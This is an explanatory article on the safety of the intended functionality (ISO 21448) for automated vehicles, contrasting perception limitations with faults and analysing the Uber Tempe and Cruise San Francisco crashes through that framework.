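# Harm from AI systems that work as designed but misperceive their surroundings

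## Faults, limitations and the safety of the intended functionality

Automated emergency braking monitors the road ahead and applies a car's brakes when a collision is near. It can endanger people either because a part fails or because the system misperceives the road. If the radar fails, the system doesn't detect a stopped lorry ahead and doesn't brake. A mechanic could find the faulty radar and replace it. But the system can also mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake hard on an open highway, even though every part works and the software runs as its makers built it. There is then no faulty part to replace, because the danger comes from a mismatch between the road and the system's representation of it.

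Safety engineers class protection against the dead radar as functional safety, and protection against the mistaken road sign as safety of the intended functionality, usually shortened to SOTIF. ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on SOTIF for road vehicles, uses the road sign as an example (ISO, 2022). The SOTIF problem arises for any machine that acts on what it perceives of its surroundings, but the terms come from the car industry and most of the worked examples concern driving.

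### Faults and functional safety

The older of the two fields is based on the idea of a fault. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail", as quoted in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a help page from a maker of engineering software. An item is, roughly, the system that carries out a function in the vehicle, and an element is a part of it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the first part of the standard, gives a simple example in which two sensors measure the same temperature. If their readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats the difference as a fault and switches to a safe state.

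Faults are either random or systematic. A random hardware fault occurs when a component fails at an unpredictable time. A systematic fault, such as a coding error, is present in every copy of the product from the day it ships. ISO 21448 excludes both kinds, which ISO 26262 covers.

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and ISO calls a risk unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable in a given context by the moral standards of their society. A car can therefore be functionally safe and still hurt someone. How much effort a manufacturer must make depends on the risk, and ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most stringent.

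### Functional insufficiencies

SOTIF is defined similarly, but the hazards have a different cause. It is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies, either in the intended functionality or in its implementation. ISO defines "intended functionality" as the vehicle's specified functionality, not as what the designers had in mind.

A functional insufficiency may lie in the specification or in technical performance. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the developers' description of what the system should do. In one of ISO's examples, the specification of the following distance for adaptive cruise control (which holds a set speed and slows for traffic) is incomplete, so the car drives too close to the vehicle in front. In another, the specification omits an uncommon road sign, and the system cannot handle it. A performance insufficiency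 is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor with too short a range, a computer that is too slow, or limited braking or steering. The emergency brake that mistakes a sign for a car has a performance insufficiency, because its perception is inaccurate or its algorithm misclassifies objects.

Neither kind causes harm unless a triggering condition, meaning a specific condition of the driving situation, activates it. ISO calls a limit only a *potential* functional insufficiency until an analyst has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. Every sensor has a finite range, for example, but on many roads and at many speeds that range is ample.

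ISO warns that the "intended" behaviour, meaning what the developer specified, may not match what the driver expects the car to do, even where that behaviour poses no unreasonable risk.

### Scenarios, operating conditions and misuse

The same limitation can be harmless on one road and dangerous on another, so analysts need a way to describe situations. They start from the scene, a snapshot of the road, the weather, the traffic and everyone present. A scenario links several scenes over time through actions, such as a driver assistance function switching on the hazard lights, and events, such as a tree falling across the street 50 m ahead of the car. It can also include goals, such as staying between the lane markings, and values, such as putting pedestrian safety before avoiding property damage.

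In a note to its definition of a scene, ISO states that only a simulation can contain a complete and objective scene, and that on a real road, sensors or human eyes supply an incomplete, uncertain and possibly wrong projection of what is there.

Developers specify the conditions under which an automated driving system will work, called its operational design domain. These conditions may concern place, time or environment, as well as the system's own state, including its speed and computing capacity. No manufacturer tries to cover every scenario. The domain of a function for highways, for example, leaves out city streets.

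The importance of the domain depends on the level of automation, which runs from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 1, the driver and the system share control of steering and speed. At Level 2, the system controls both while the driver monitors the road. At Level 3, the system also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system does not need that person within a limited domain, and a Level 5 system has no such limit.

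People also use these systems in ways that the manufacturer did not intend, which ISO calls misuse. The term excludes deliberate tampering and any intention to cause harm; overconfidence in the system is a more typical cause. Direct misuse can contribute to the hazardous behaviour. For example, if a driver activates a highway function in a city, the car may not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the outcome worse without changing the system's behaviour. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free Level 2 assistant with known perception problems steers the car, so nobody corrects the assistant if it makes a mistake. A passenger who unbuckles the seat belt during an automated journey also counts, because the injuries in a crash would be more severe.

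A driver who sleeps at the wheel is misusing the system, whether or not a cabin camera detects it. But if the system should have been able to detect the misuse and could not, that inability is itself a functional insufficiency. If the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, the manufacturer therefore cannot attribute the harm to the driver alone.

### What a perception model does

ISO says such insufficiencies are particularly relevant to machine learning. The reason is how developers make perception software. A camera produces a grid of coloured points, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, produces a cloud of points in space. The software that plans the car's path can do little with either, so perception software first turns them into a list of objects. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for automated vehicles in which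 each entry on the list gives an object's class (car, pedestrian and so on), position and orientation.

Developers can write some of this software by hand. Aslam and colleagues include a hand-written backup that groups nearby lidar points into clusters, applies fixed size limits and fits simple shapes to the clusters, with rectangles representing vehicles and cylinders representing pedestrians. An engineer can read those rules and predict that the software might mistake a post of the right size for a person.

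Most such systems perceive their surroundings mainly through a trained model. Developers collect many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output matches the marks as closely as possible, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like. The model then also produces an answer for images outside the collection.

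It is hard to see how anyone could write a complete specification for perception. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and pointed to evidence that rules capture human categories of this kind only in part, so that examples have to supply the rest. A specification in terms of pixels would have to allow for every posture and every kind of light. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the lack of an explicit specification as a virtue of these algorithms, since it suits them to problems that nobody can specify in detail. ISO/PAS 8800, a separate ISO document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, defines an AI model partly by this lack. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, quote its description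 of a model that produces its inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". They add that a model may have up to trillions of interacting parameters, so engineers cannot recover the missing specification by inspecting the finished model either.

Developers do write requirements for parts of the task. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) includes a testable requirement that no box a detector draws around a pedestrian be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. This specifies how tightly the box must fit but not what counts as a person, which is harder to specify. AMLAS calls the difference between what people want from the component and what they have specified a "semantic gap".

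Salay and Czarnecki argue that the training images cannot serve as the specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, including ones nobody has encountered, whereas a training set is finite and may not be representative. It is most likely to have too few of the rare dangerous cases.

They also estimated how this loss affects the use of ISO 26262, whose part on software lists 83 methods for preventing, finding or tolerating faults. They counted the verification and testing methods that would remain usable, giving more weight to those that the standard recommends more strongly. By this weighted count, 50% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods remained usable without a specification, even when a person could read the software. With a specification but an unreadable model, 26% of verification methods and 97% of testing methods remained usable. They gave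 no figure for software that lacks both a full specification and a readable interior, as pedestrian detectors commonly do.

Written requirements, where they exist, tend to go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers, largely from the Swedish automotive industry. They found that when developers retrain the model or change its sensors, the documents no longer describe what the system does, a problem they call semantic drift. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they show how it happens.

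*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts" to work around the lack of specifications for learned modules. For each true state of the vehicle, a contract gives a range that should contain the perception module's output. Researchers can then analyse whether the controller stays within safe limits for every output in that range, without modelling the perception module itself. Earlier work built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. However, researchers can check whether a module satisfies its contract only by comparing recorded inputs and outputs, so the safety argument still depends on sampling.

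### Which standard covers what

Three standards cover most of this area. ISO 26262 deals with faults, ISO 21448 with functional insufficiencies, and ISO/SAE 21434 with deliberate attacks. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets out a scheme for managing a vehicle's security risks from concept to scrapping. A problem with emergency braking could come under any of the three, depending on whether the radar has failed, the software has misread a sign, or an intruder has sent a false command.

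ISO maps the causes of hazardous events to standards in more detail, roughly as follows (some of the examples are added for illustration):

| Cause | Example | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in an electrical or electronic system | Dead radar | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiency, including that of AI-based algorithms | Road sign taken for a vehicle | ISO 21448 |
| Inadequate user interface | Driver believes a function is on when it is off | ISO 21448 and a European statement of principles |
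| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Driver asleep at Level 2 | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Surroundings of the vehicle | Weather, other road users | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others |
| Attack on a security weakness | False command to the brakes | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| The technology itself | Lidar beam that damages an eye | Specialised standards such as IEC 60825 |

The first two rows are separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses departures from it, while ISO 21448 addresses whether the functionality was safe to begin with. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, a point on which engineers still disagree, but defends the separation for a practical reason: the two call for different measures.

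ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on proper awareness of the situation and where that awareness comes from complex sensors and algorithms. It extends to remote operation, and to contact with a back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions. Besides faults, attacks and harm from the technology itself, it excludes:

- electric shock, fire, smoke, radiation, toxicity and similar hazards, unless the intended functionality directly causes them;
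- deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse;
- functions of existing systems for which engineers already have well-trusted methods of testing, such as airbags and stability control.

Mopeds are outside its scope too, as are vehicles that are not in series production.

### From the 2019 specification to the second edition

ISO 21448 fills a gap left by ISO 26262. The first edition of ISO 26262 stated that it did not address the nominal performance of electronic systems, that is, how well they work when nothing is broken (ISO, 2011). The 2018 edition dropped that statement but still covered only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour.

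ISO first tried to fill this gap in January 2019 with *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. It was meant mainly for emergency systems and for driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, and stated that higher levels might need additional measures. It covered activities only up to validation, before the product reached customers. It defined a "performance limitation" but had no separate entry for a gap in a system's specification or for the operational design domain.

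ISO published the full standard in June 2022 and has withdrawn the 2019 document. The 2022 standard covers Levels 1 to 5. It adds a clause on the operation phase, under which manufacturers keep watching for hazards once customers are using the function, and it revises the definitions to clarify how a hazard arises.

A second edition of the 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality is under way. According to DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards body's page on the project, work began on 14 October 2025, and the international working group on functional safety is responsible for it. On 3 July 2026 the project reached stage 20.20, an early stage at which experts begin to study a working draft. ISO's draft, still titled *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, has the same statement of scope as the 2022 edition, which remains the published standard. ISO 26262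 is also under revision, and the comment period on a working draft of its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, closed on 3 March 2026. A committee draft, ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, would extend the approach beyond road vehicles to machines used in construction and mining.

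## How a misperception becomes an accident

A misperception does not hurt anyone by itself. Several other conditions have to hold at the same time, and ISO arranges them in a chain of cause and effect that begins with something on the road and ends with an injury. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) offers a simple case, a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. On a straight road the limitation has no effect. On a bend with a slower car ahead, the radar detects that car late. The example stops there, but the remaining links are easy to supply:

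1. Triggering condition: there is a slower car ahead in the same lane on a bend.
2. Functional insufficiency: the radar's field of view is too narrow, and the bend makes this matter.
3. Output insufficiency: the radar reports the slower car late.
4. Hazardous behaviour: the vehicle keeps its speed for too long.
5. Hazard: the vehicle could run into something ahead of it.
6. Hazardous event: the hazard arises in a scenario where it can lead to harm, because the slower car is close.
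7. Harm: nobody gains control in time, and the collision injures someone.

An output insufficiency occurs in one element of the vehicle, such as the radar, whereas hazardous behaviour involves the whole vehicle. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists typical output insufficiencies: a missed object, a "ghost" object that does not exist, and a wrong prediction of where something will move. Whether such an error makes the vehicle behave hazardously often depends on how long it lasts. If a detector misses an obstacle in a single camera frame, the vehicle makes up for it by braking slightly harder a moment later, but if the detector misses the obstacle in every frame for two seconds, there may be no room left to brake.

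Failing to act can be hazardous behaviour. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) gives the example of an automated vehicle following a truck with plates of ice on top. The vehicle's sensors can observe only part of the truck's load, which is a performance insufficiency, so the vehicle does not adjust its distance, and this omission is the hazardous behaviour. If the ice then falls, an insufficiency of specification also affects the vehicle's response, because the developers specified an inadequate evasive manoeuvre. Swerving is not always hazardous, and one hazardous behaviour can create several hazards.

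ISO treats the hazard, which the vehicle's behaviour creates, as the source of the harm. The surrounding scenario and the failure to regain control contribute to the harm, but ISO says in its notes that neither is the source.

### Single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies

Some insufficiencies lead to hazardous behaviour without any other weakness in the system contributing. ISO calls these single-point functional insufficiencies. A multiple-point insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with insufficiencies of other elements. The same limitation can be either kind, depending on the system's architecture.

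Suppose a camera sometimes misses pedestrians at night. In a car that brakes based on the camera alone, this is a single-point insufficiency. In a car that brakes when either the camera or the radar reports an obstacle, it is a multiple-point insufficiency, because the car fails to brake only if the radar misses the pedestrian too. But adding the radar also makes unnecessary braking more likely, because the car now brakes if either sensor reports an object that isn't there. Each sensor's false alarms are therefore single-point insufficiencies.

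### The inattentive supervisor

In cars up to Level 2, the driver is the last defence against hazardous behaviour. ISO works through the loss of this defence with a highway assistant that has a cabin camera to detect an inattentive driver. For harm to occur, three things must coincide:

- a condition on the road activates an insufficiency in the car's sensing, and the car follows a wrong path;
- the driver is not paying attention and does not correct it in time;
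- another condition activates an insufficiency in the cabin camera, so the system does not detect the inattention.

The driver's inattention is indirect misuse, so ISO does not count it as a triggering condition. Such a case typically involves two functional insufficiencies, one in how the system perceives the road and one in how it monitors the driver.

The three events are not independent, because a supervisor's attention depends on how the automation performs. Their joint probability is therefore not simply the product of three small numbers. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reviewed research on the subject and noted that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its supervisor less likely to notice when it fails. The Board drew on this research in its investigation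 of the first of two crashes that illustrate the whole chain.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car.

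The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. The car was travelling at 44 mph. From then on the system tracked an object, but it never classified the object as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
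| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. It generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, so it repeatedly lost the data showing that the woman was walking across the road the whole time.

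At 1.5 seconds, with the object partly in its lane, the system planned to steer around it to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked.

The system registered an emergency only at that point. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause needless, violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the permitted braking to prevent the collision. In that case, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually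 rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Even without the pause, the car would not have reached its maximum permitted braking before impact. Its deceleration could increase at no more than 5 m/s³, so reaching the maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the system recognised the emergency.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off when Uber's system was driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. However, when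 Thatcham Research, a British test centre, tested a standard car of the same model on a closed course, the car also avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed markedly before hitting it.

The operator was also meant to prevent a crash, but she looked down about 6 seconds before impact and did not look up again until about 1 second before. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

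NTSB did not use ISO's categories, and ISO 21448 is written for series-production vehicles, not prototypes. Its definitions nevertheless fit the steps well, and Uber's later changes addressed each of them:

| Step | Category | What Uber changed |
|---|---|---|
| The classification keeps changing and is never "pedestrian" | Performance insufficiency | Updated the perception software |
| Each change erases the object's previous positions | Insufficiency of specification | Kept the positions after a change of class |
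| Pedestrians away from crosswalks have no goal of crossing | Insufficiency of specification | Added crossing mid-block as a possible goal |
| The software suppresses braking for a second and does not brake hard merely to reduce harm | Insufficiency of specification | Removed the pause, allowed hard braking to reduce harm and raised the 5 m/s³ limit to 20 |
| Volvo's automatic braking is off | Insufficiency of specification | Changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on |
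| The operator watches her phone | Indirect misuse | Put two people in each car and retrained them |
| Nothing detects her inattention during the drive | Insufficiency of specification | Installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |

Two of these labels are debatable. The NTSB gave two reasons why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. One was the difficulty of identifying objects, which suggests a performance insufficiency. The other was that she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers, which suggests an insufficiency of specification. The limitation was probably some of both.

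The operator's behaviour is also a borderline case, since ISO excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, and Uber prohibited phones at the wheel. Misuse is still the better label because Uber could foresee the behaviour. NTSB called prolonged visual distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", and Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018. The company had nonetheless cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin video.

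Each step mattered more because of the others. The software's changing labels for the woman would have mattered much less if it had kept her previous positions. Its late recognition of the emergency would have mattered less if the car had then braked hard immediately. An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash despite the software's limitations.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to counter their complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It found that the pedestrian also contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, as did Arizona by not overseeing testing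 sufficiently.

NTSB's order is almost the reverse of ISO's. NTSB put the loss of the last defence first, whereas ISO's model treats the hazard created by the car's own behaviour as the source of the harm and the operator's inattention as a contributing factor. The two accounts agree on the facts but serve different purposes. ISO's order is more useful to a developer because it focuses on the parts the developer can redesign.

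Uber simulated the crash using its September 2018 software. The new version classified the woman correctly at about 88 m, began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, and avoided her. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the result does not show which change was sufficient. Uber also reported that removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

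### San Francisco, October 2023

The second crash involved a driverless taxi with nobody inside to supervise it, run in San Francisco by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, the taxi struck a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 m. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise (2024) released an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired, which found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, took this finding as a reason to look beyond implementation defects to functional insufficiencies.

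The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. Before that impact, the taxi's software had predicted paths for both the Nissan and the woman, and the paths were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's own, not whether the two might conflict with each other. This omission is an insufficiency of specification.

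After the Nissan struck the woman, the taxi's perception software tracked and classified her only intermittently, which is a performance insufficiency. The software detected "occupied space" ahead and ordered the taxi to brake and steer, but only a quarter of a second before impact. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent and Koopman differ on how avoidable this first impact was. Exponent calculated that, to avoid it, the system had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, at the moment the woman landed in the lane, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have reacted in time. Koopman criticizes the taxi's speed before that moment. While she was crossing its lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California's rules require drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian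 in a crosswalk. Koopman's criticism is compatible with Exponent's finding, which concerns reactions after the danger became visible. Koopman's point matters more for the design of such cars, because a lower speed helps even when the software fails to predict the danger.

The dragging had different causes. After a collision, the software decided whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. Just before impact, the taxi's lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the taxi, not in front of it, and the software recorded a side collision. It stopped the car and, about 0.05 seconds later, started it moving again to pull over, as its developers had specified for a side collision.

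Exponent ruled out the missing "pedestrian" label as the cause of the movement after the collision, because when choosing that response the software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person. The error was in where the software located the pedestrian.

Several other things had to go wrong too:

- The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the place as a stopping point.
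- A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.
- The car asked its remote assistance centre for help but did not wait for an answer. By the time staff connected, it was already moving.

The camera's miss is a performance insufficiency, and the decision to let the car move without confirmation is an insufficiency of specification. The map error is harder to classify because ISO includes map information in the evaluation of functional insufficiencies, yet a wrong map entry looks much like an ordinary coding error. Cruise called the map error a contributing factor but not a leading cause.

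According to Exponent, the dragging happened only because the software got the impact location wrong, the map label was wrong, and a rule sent the car to the roadside after a side collision. The software would have ordered an emergency stop if it had located the impact correctly, and a correct map would have shown that the car was already in an acceptable place. The car could also have stayed still if it had recognised the legs or waited for the remote staff.

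The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others. Software that monitors the car for malfunctions then put it into a degraded state, which finally made it stop. The software had not detected a person. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m).

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur for this reason once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven little more than five million miles, so ordinary driving would have been unlikely to reveal the problem in advance. Some of its staff had dismissed the scenario as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that it is foreseeable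 for a pedestrian to be thrown into another lane, even if the exact sequence is rare.

The recall changed the collision detection software, and Cruise said that the updated car would have stayed where it was. Koopman's recommendation addresses a later step in the accident by having the car wait, after a crash that may have injured a pedestrian, until a person confirms that it can move. Under that rule, the taxi would have remained stationary even though its software had misjudged the woman's position.

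## Whether a limitation differs from a fault

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified the object. Under ISO 21448's definitions, this was an insufficiency of specification, because the developers had designed the software to do it. But an engineer could also call it a systematic fault, since it was a design mistake and every copy of the software contained it.

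The wording of ISO 26262 gives that engineer some support. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) quotes the standard's statement that only "a change of the design", the documentation or something similar can remove the cause of a systematic software failure. This also fits a trained model. A detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat will normally miss her every time it processes the same image, and its makers have to change the model to correct the error.

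ISO concedes that this reading is possible but still distinguishes the two, because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe. An engineer finds a fault by comparing what the system does with what its specification requires, and a functional insufficiency by comparing the specified behaviour, or the best that the technology can achieve, with what would be safe on the road. Uber's software could have passed the first comparison, because a reviewer checking the code against the design would have found that it discarded the old positions as the design required.

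This justifies separate work, but it doesn't clearly distinguish two kinds of cause. Whether a wrong output departs from the specification depends on what somebody has written down. Suppose a detector draws a box 15% larger than the pedestrian inside it. If the developers allow an excess of only 10%, as in the AMLAS example, the detector violates a requirement and an engineer could report a systematic fault. If they have written no such requirement, the same box is at most a performance insufficiency. ISO's definition of intended behaviour makes the distinction even harder, because it takes account of the inherent limits of the components and technology, so a limit that the developer knows about and accepts is part of the intended behaviour.

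Faults and limitations can also combine. ISO 21448 allows the description of a scene to include failed parts of the vehicle. A car with a failed camera may have to rely on a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. An analyst who studies only the failure or only the limitation will underestimate the danger.

### One analysis or several

Faults and limitations are usually analyzed separately, which lets each team use methods suited to its problem. But a reassuring result from the fault analysis can lead people to skip the analysis of limitations. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe this as a persistent misunderstanding in the industry.

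The misunderstanding starts with how ISO 26262 rates hazards. Analysts score the severity of the possible harm (S0 to S3), how often the car is exposed to the situation (E1 to E4) and how hard the event is to control (C0 to C3). Together, these scores give a grade from A to D, or "QM" (quality management), which means the hazard needs no special measures against faults.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm apply this to a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception module determines whether the car is on a motorway. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road nearby, but the module misidentifies it as the motorway, so the system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

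The fault analysis rates unintended activation of the feature S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM (quality management), the rating below A. The SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) analysis gives the same severity and controllability, but it requires an assessment of the residual risk for any hazard that scores above zero on both, whatever its exposure. With the same severity and controllability, an exposure of E3 would have raised the fault rating to A, and E4 to B. The QM rating therefore depends on the situation being uncommon, and doesn't show that a misperception there would be harmless.

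The analysts also justified the rating by arguing that drivers are responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. Abbaspour and colleagues find this unconvincing for hands-off driving, because drivers may not know which conditions the feature works in.

The paper proposes a full SOTIF analysis of every AI perception component, whatever its fault rating, followed by an AI-specific analysis if the first reveals a hazard. The two analyses stay separate, despite the word "holistic" in the paper's title. As a proof of concept, the paper derives requirements for the module, including at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The second limit is much stricter, because the module has to compute its confidence at least five times a second, and at that rate 99% accuracy alone would allow 1,800 errors in ten hours.

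Their example shows that a fault rating cannot replace a SOTIF analysis. It does not show how often skipping that analysis is dangerous in practice, because they assumed that the residual risk exceeded the acceptance criterion and did not measure it.

Nolte and colleagues would postpone deciding whether a cause is a limitation or a fault. They start with the behaviour of the whole vehicle and set safety goals for it before asking what might cause a violation. In their hypothetical case, a car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is staying in the lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake, and the goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The goal is the same whether the cause is an electrical failure, a sensor's limits, a trained model's limits or a gap in the specification.

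The developers look for the cause only then, and here it is a specification that omits areas hidden from view. They can add hidden areas to the car's model of its surroundings and require the car to respond to pedestrians who may be in them. If the car uses a trained model to perceive its surroundings, the training data must contain labelled examples of hidden areas.

This order would have guarded against the mistake with the hands-off feature, because the analysis would have started from a car steering itself on the wrong road, whether the cause was a broken receiver or a misclassified road. But this order only delays sorting the causes, because engineers still need different methods for each. Nolte and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out a complete way to derive requirements for a trained model from goals for the vehicle.

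### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects component failure as the general model of accidents. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which ISO lists in the bibliography of ISO 21448, treats safety as a problem of control. In this view, accidents happen when the software, people and organisations that control a process do not keep it within safe limits, which can occur even when every component meets its requirements. Reliability is then different from safety, because a reliable component can do the same dangerous thing every time. Leveson therefore designed her hazard analysis method, STPA, to identify unsafe control actions.

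Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, makes a related case about AI. Failure modes and effects analysis, a method from hardware engineering, traces what happens if each part of a system fails. It uses measured failure rates, such as the mean time between failures. Software has no comparable rate because it doesn't wear out, and a study of parts can miss hazards that arise from their interaction. Khlaaf adds that safety engineers base their concerns on the harm a system could do while *meeting* its specification.

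The Tempe crash fits this account well, because the one-second suppression of braking, the disabling of Volvo's automatic emergency braking and the operator's distraction each removed a defence, and none involved a broken part. The boundary between fault and limitation matters less to Leveson, because either can lead a controller to act unsafely.

Components still break, and failure rates help predict when a radar will fail. Khlaaf would keep the hardware methods for component defects, as part of a broader assessment of the system. There is more disagreement about AI models themselves. Abbaspour and colleagues list failure modes and effects analysis among the methods suitable for them, alongside STPA, while Khlaaf considers it unsuitable. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a failure mode. If a missed detection counts, an analyst can usefully trace its effects through the rest of the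 car. But the method cannot supply a failure rate for the model or reveal errors that nobody thought to list.

### AI errors in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) keeps the distinction but covers both sides of it. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctioning AI and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. According to ISO's statement of scope, the risks come from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in AI elements. A missed pedestrian, a mistake in the code that runs the model and a corrupted memory cell could all fall under this one document.

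It also proposes a causal model of functional insufficiencies in AI, and derives safety requirements and risk-reduction measures from it. Root causes and the effects of errors on safety have separate subclauses, so an engineer can judge how dangerous an error is without first finding out what caused it.

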